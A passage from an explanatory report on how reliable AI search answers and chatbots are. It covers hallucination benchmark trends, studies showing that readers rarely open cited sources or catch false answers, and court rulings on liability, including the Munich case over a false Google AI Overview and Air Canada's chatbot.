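Like the studies of summaries, these tests don't measure how often people would get the same questions wrong with an ordinary search engine. The AI Overviews audit comes closest, because it compares the cited sites with the ordinary results. But it scores the sites only for general credibility and doesn't check what a reader would have concluded from them. Without that comparison, 14% could mean that chatbots mislead voters who would otherwise have found the right date, or that they do about as well as a hurried search. The first seems more likely for voting deadlines, since the official page is usually easy to find.

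### What repeated measurements show

Trends are visible only on tests that have been repeated. On one of these, AA-Omniscience, scores have risen a lot. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a best net score of 13, with only four of 40 models above zero. GPT-5.5's April 2026 results work out to a net score of 20. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on the newer version of the test, where most models score lower than on the old one, so the change of version can't explain the rise.

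The lowest hallucination rates have also fallen. After GPT-5.5's release, the lowest rate on the original test was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4%, but on the newer version of the test, so the two are only roughly comparable. Two earlier Gemini models are easier to compare because they were both scored on the original test. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would be from 88% to 50%.

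Models have improved by knowing more and by abstaining more readily. GPT-5.5 gained 14 points over GPT-5.4, mostly from extra knowledge, and it answered about as often when unsure. The two Gemini 4 models at the top of the hallucination table differ from GPT-5.5 mainly in abstaining more when unsure. The differences between companies suggest that post-training choices still largely determine how often a model guesses. Switching from one leading chatbot to another may therefore change the number of false answers a user sees more than waiting for the next version of the same chatbot.

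There is less evidence about systems that read the web. The BBC ran its own smaller study in early 2025, in which 51% of answers to its questions had a significant problem. In the second study, a few months later, the share among answers to the BBC's questions was 37%. The drop is encouraging, but two studies are too few to establish a rate of progress.

Cited pages also appear to support AI answers much better than they did. In early 2023, Liu and his co-authors found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences from four AI search engines. In 2026, an audit found support for 89% of the claims in Google's overviews. Part of the difference comes from easier scoring, because the newer audit checked claims instead of whole sentences and compared them with every page on the list instead of only the attached citations.

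## Whether readers check, and who is liable for errors

Citations in AI answers have improved, but even a perfect citation protects readers only if they open it, and browsing records show that they rarely do. Courts have begun to decide whether a company that publishes a false answer can use the links beside it as a defence.

### How often people open the sources

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. The participants made 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

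| What people did next | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. The researchers collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches, and looked for clicks only on the first three cited links. Overviews change often, so the researchers probably matched some clicks against the wrong links. They also counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, which could mean the person had switched to another program. Google called the study's method flawed and its set of queries skewed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

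This comparison also can't show that the overviews caused the difference, because Google displays them more often for some kinds of questions than for others. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but other differences between the searches could still explain part of it.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For 374 participants, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

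In their first draft, from April, Agarwal and Sen reported that overviews cut clicks to other websites by 38% and raised searches without any such click by 33%. In their June revision, the figures were 39.8% and 34.5%. The table shows the revised results for searches that triggered an overview, or would have if the extension had not hidden it.

| Outcome | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
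| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no click to another website | 73% | 54% |

The 34.5% relative increase is a rise of 19 percentage points. When a search did not trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Hiding overviews at the very top of the page, where Google usually puts them, raised clicks by 88%, while hiding lower ones made no difference. But Google chooses the position, so the searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways.

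Links inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of clicks on pages with an overview, people opened a cited source about three times per hundred overviews, which is more often than in the 2025 study but still very rare. Some of those clicks weren't checks, since people also open a source to read more.

People who were comfortable with AI tools relied on the overviews more. In the April draft, hiding an overview increased their clicks by about 0.28 per search, compared with 0.15 for everyone else. The effect was also larger for people over 37. Stated trust in AI-generated information made no statistically significant difference.

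### Satisfaction is not accuracy

After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were almost identical whether or not people had seen overviews, with overall satisfaction at about 4 out of 5. Over 95% either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert visitors from publishers without measurably improving the search experience.

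That conclusion is fair, but a survey about Google in general could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. It also doesn't measure errors, since someone who reads a wrong opening time may be satisfied until they arrive and find the place closed. The experiment did not test whether either group ended up with true answers, so the lost clicks could mean that people learned less or only that they had less to read.

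Two weeks is also too short to show how habits develop. People might start to check after an overview misleads them, or gradually stop checking. They may also click less as search becomes more conversational. Participants using AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary Google page across all searches. But many participants dropped out of the AI Mode group or found ways around the extension, so those who remained were not a random sample. These results all come from desktop computers. On a phone, an overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", according to Chapekis and colleagues.

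If websites get fewer visits, readers could eventually have fewer sources to check answers against. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages as Google introduced overviews in the US. Xu and colleagues cite their estimate that overviews reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. Agarwal and Sen point out that this design can't rule out other causes that affected English readers at the same time. Many publishers depend on visits for income, and Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that overviews cite. However, these studies don't measure whether lost traffic has led anyone to stop publishing reliable pages.

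### How well people spot a false answer

If readers could recognise errors on sight, it would matter less that they don't open the sources. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether 560 US adults could do so. Each read nine answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. Three answers were true, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. For a question about swallowing chewing gum, the minor hallucination was that gum can often block the intestines, and the major one was that the gum wrapped itself around the internal organs and caused an urge to tell jokes.

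One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves.

| Group | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated answers with a minor error only about a third of a point below true ones. Even answers with major hallucinations averaged 3.01, in the middle of the scale.

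Search results lowered the ratings of false answers by 0.24 to 0.38 points, or roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, whoever did the searching. The effect was modest, given that about 91% of the searches returned at least one correct answer. Minor hallucinations still scored above the midpoint. Only people who searched for themselves also gave true answers higher ratings, and they were more confident in their judgements. However, Nahar and colleagues cite work by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate misinformation sometimes became more likely to believe it.

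The experiment shows what checking can achieve, but not how often people do it. The researchers asked everyone to judge accuracy, showed one group the search results and made another upload a screenshot of its search. In ordinary use nobody gives people these prompts, and the browsing records suggest that most people would never see the correction. Developers also have a reason not to encourage checking, because participants who saw search results rated the model lower, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55.

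In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

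Hedges can therefore help, although the wording matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but…" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The benefit depends on models hedging the answers that are likely to be wrong, which current models do unreliably.

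AI summaries may also influence opinions. Xu and colleagues cite a controlled experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. Such a shift is a problem when the summary is false or one-sided and the reader doesn't look any further, but accurate information ought to change some minds.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The best-known court decision on such errors began with a search for a Munich publisher. In January 2026, Google suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") to the company's name. The AI Overview for that search opened with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, mentioned subscription traps, and advised readers on what to do. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The source it listed first, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publisher.

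The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had written to and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May that Google was directly liable for the false statements. The court issued a preliminary injunction against repeating them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

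Google's defence relied on the rules for ordinary search engines. Under a 2018 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a search engine does not have to check pages before it lists them, and has to act only when someone reports a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people need search engines to find their way around the internet, and that a duty to examine every page would threaten the engines' existence. Google argued that an overview likewise only displays information from other websites, and that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation.

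The Munich court disagreed. The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, whereas a results page lists what others have written. Above all, the overview contained statements that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publisher could not sue the owners of those pages over something they had never written, so if Google were not responsible either, the publisher might have no remedy. The court added that people don't need AI Overviews to use the internet, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

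Google also argued that readers can check the links and know not to trust AI-generated text blindly. The court accepted that readers may be able to check, but held that this does not excuse a false statement. German courts already apply the same principle to newspapers, which are liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court said that an overview is also complete in itself and gives readers no particular reason to look further. It added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The court did not rely on browsing data, but its view of readers fits the evidence that people very rarely open the cited pages.

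The court did not decide whether Google has to act only after a complaint, because Google had received one in this case. It did reject the idea that Google must correct only obvious violations. The publisher lost on two points, one of which concerned a statement that appeared in neither overview. In June, Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that the company was set to appeal.

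### Faithful summaries and company chatbots

Other German courts have been more lenient when AI Overviews were accurate. In September 2025, according to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided a trademark case in Google's favour. A perfume maker had objected to overviews that named its products and linked to sellers of cheaper imitations. *KI Flash* (2026), a briefing by the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that these overviews largely matched the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The court held that users understand such text as a summary of other people's pages, and that Google was not using the trademarks to sell anything.

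The law firm thinks the two rulings do not necessarily contradict each other. In its reading, both courts asked whether the overview still looked like a display of search results or had become Google's own statement, and the answer depended on the overview's format, structure and content. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and warns that broad liability could lead companies to block too much. Unsupported content was central to the Munich case, so an overview that adds nothing to its sources is probably safer for Google. But the Munich court also gave weight to Google's use of its own words and structure, which is true of even the most faithful summary. Until a higher court rules, it is unclear whether that alone would be enough to make Google liable.

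The Air Canada chatbot case was simpler because the airline was answering questions about its own fares. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

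As in Munich, a link to the correct information did not excuse the false answer. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Its decision does not bind other courts, and its legal basis was different from that of the Munich case. Air Canada owed a duty of care to its own customer, who had relied on the answer, while the Munich publishers were the subject of a false statement that other people read.

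Neither case covers the most common victim, a reader who acts on a false answer about someone else. A voter who missed a registration deadline because of an AI Overview could not claim damage to their reputation, as the publishers did, and would not have bought anything from Google.
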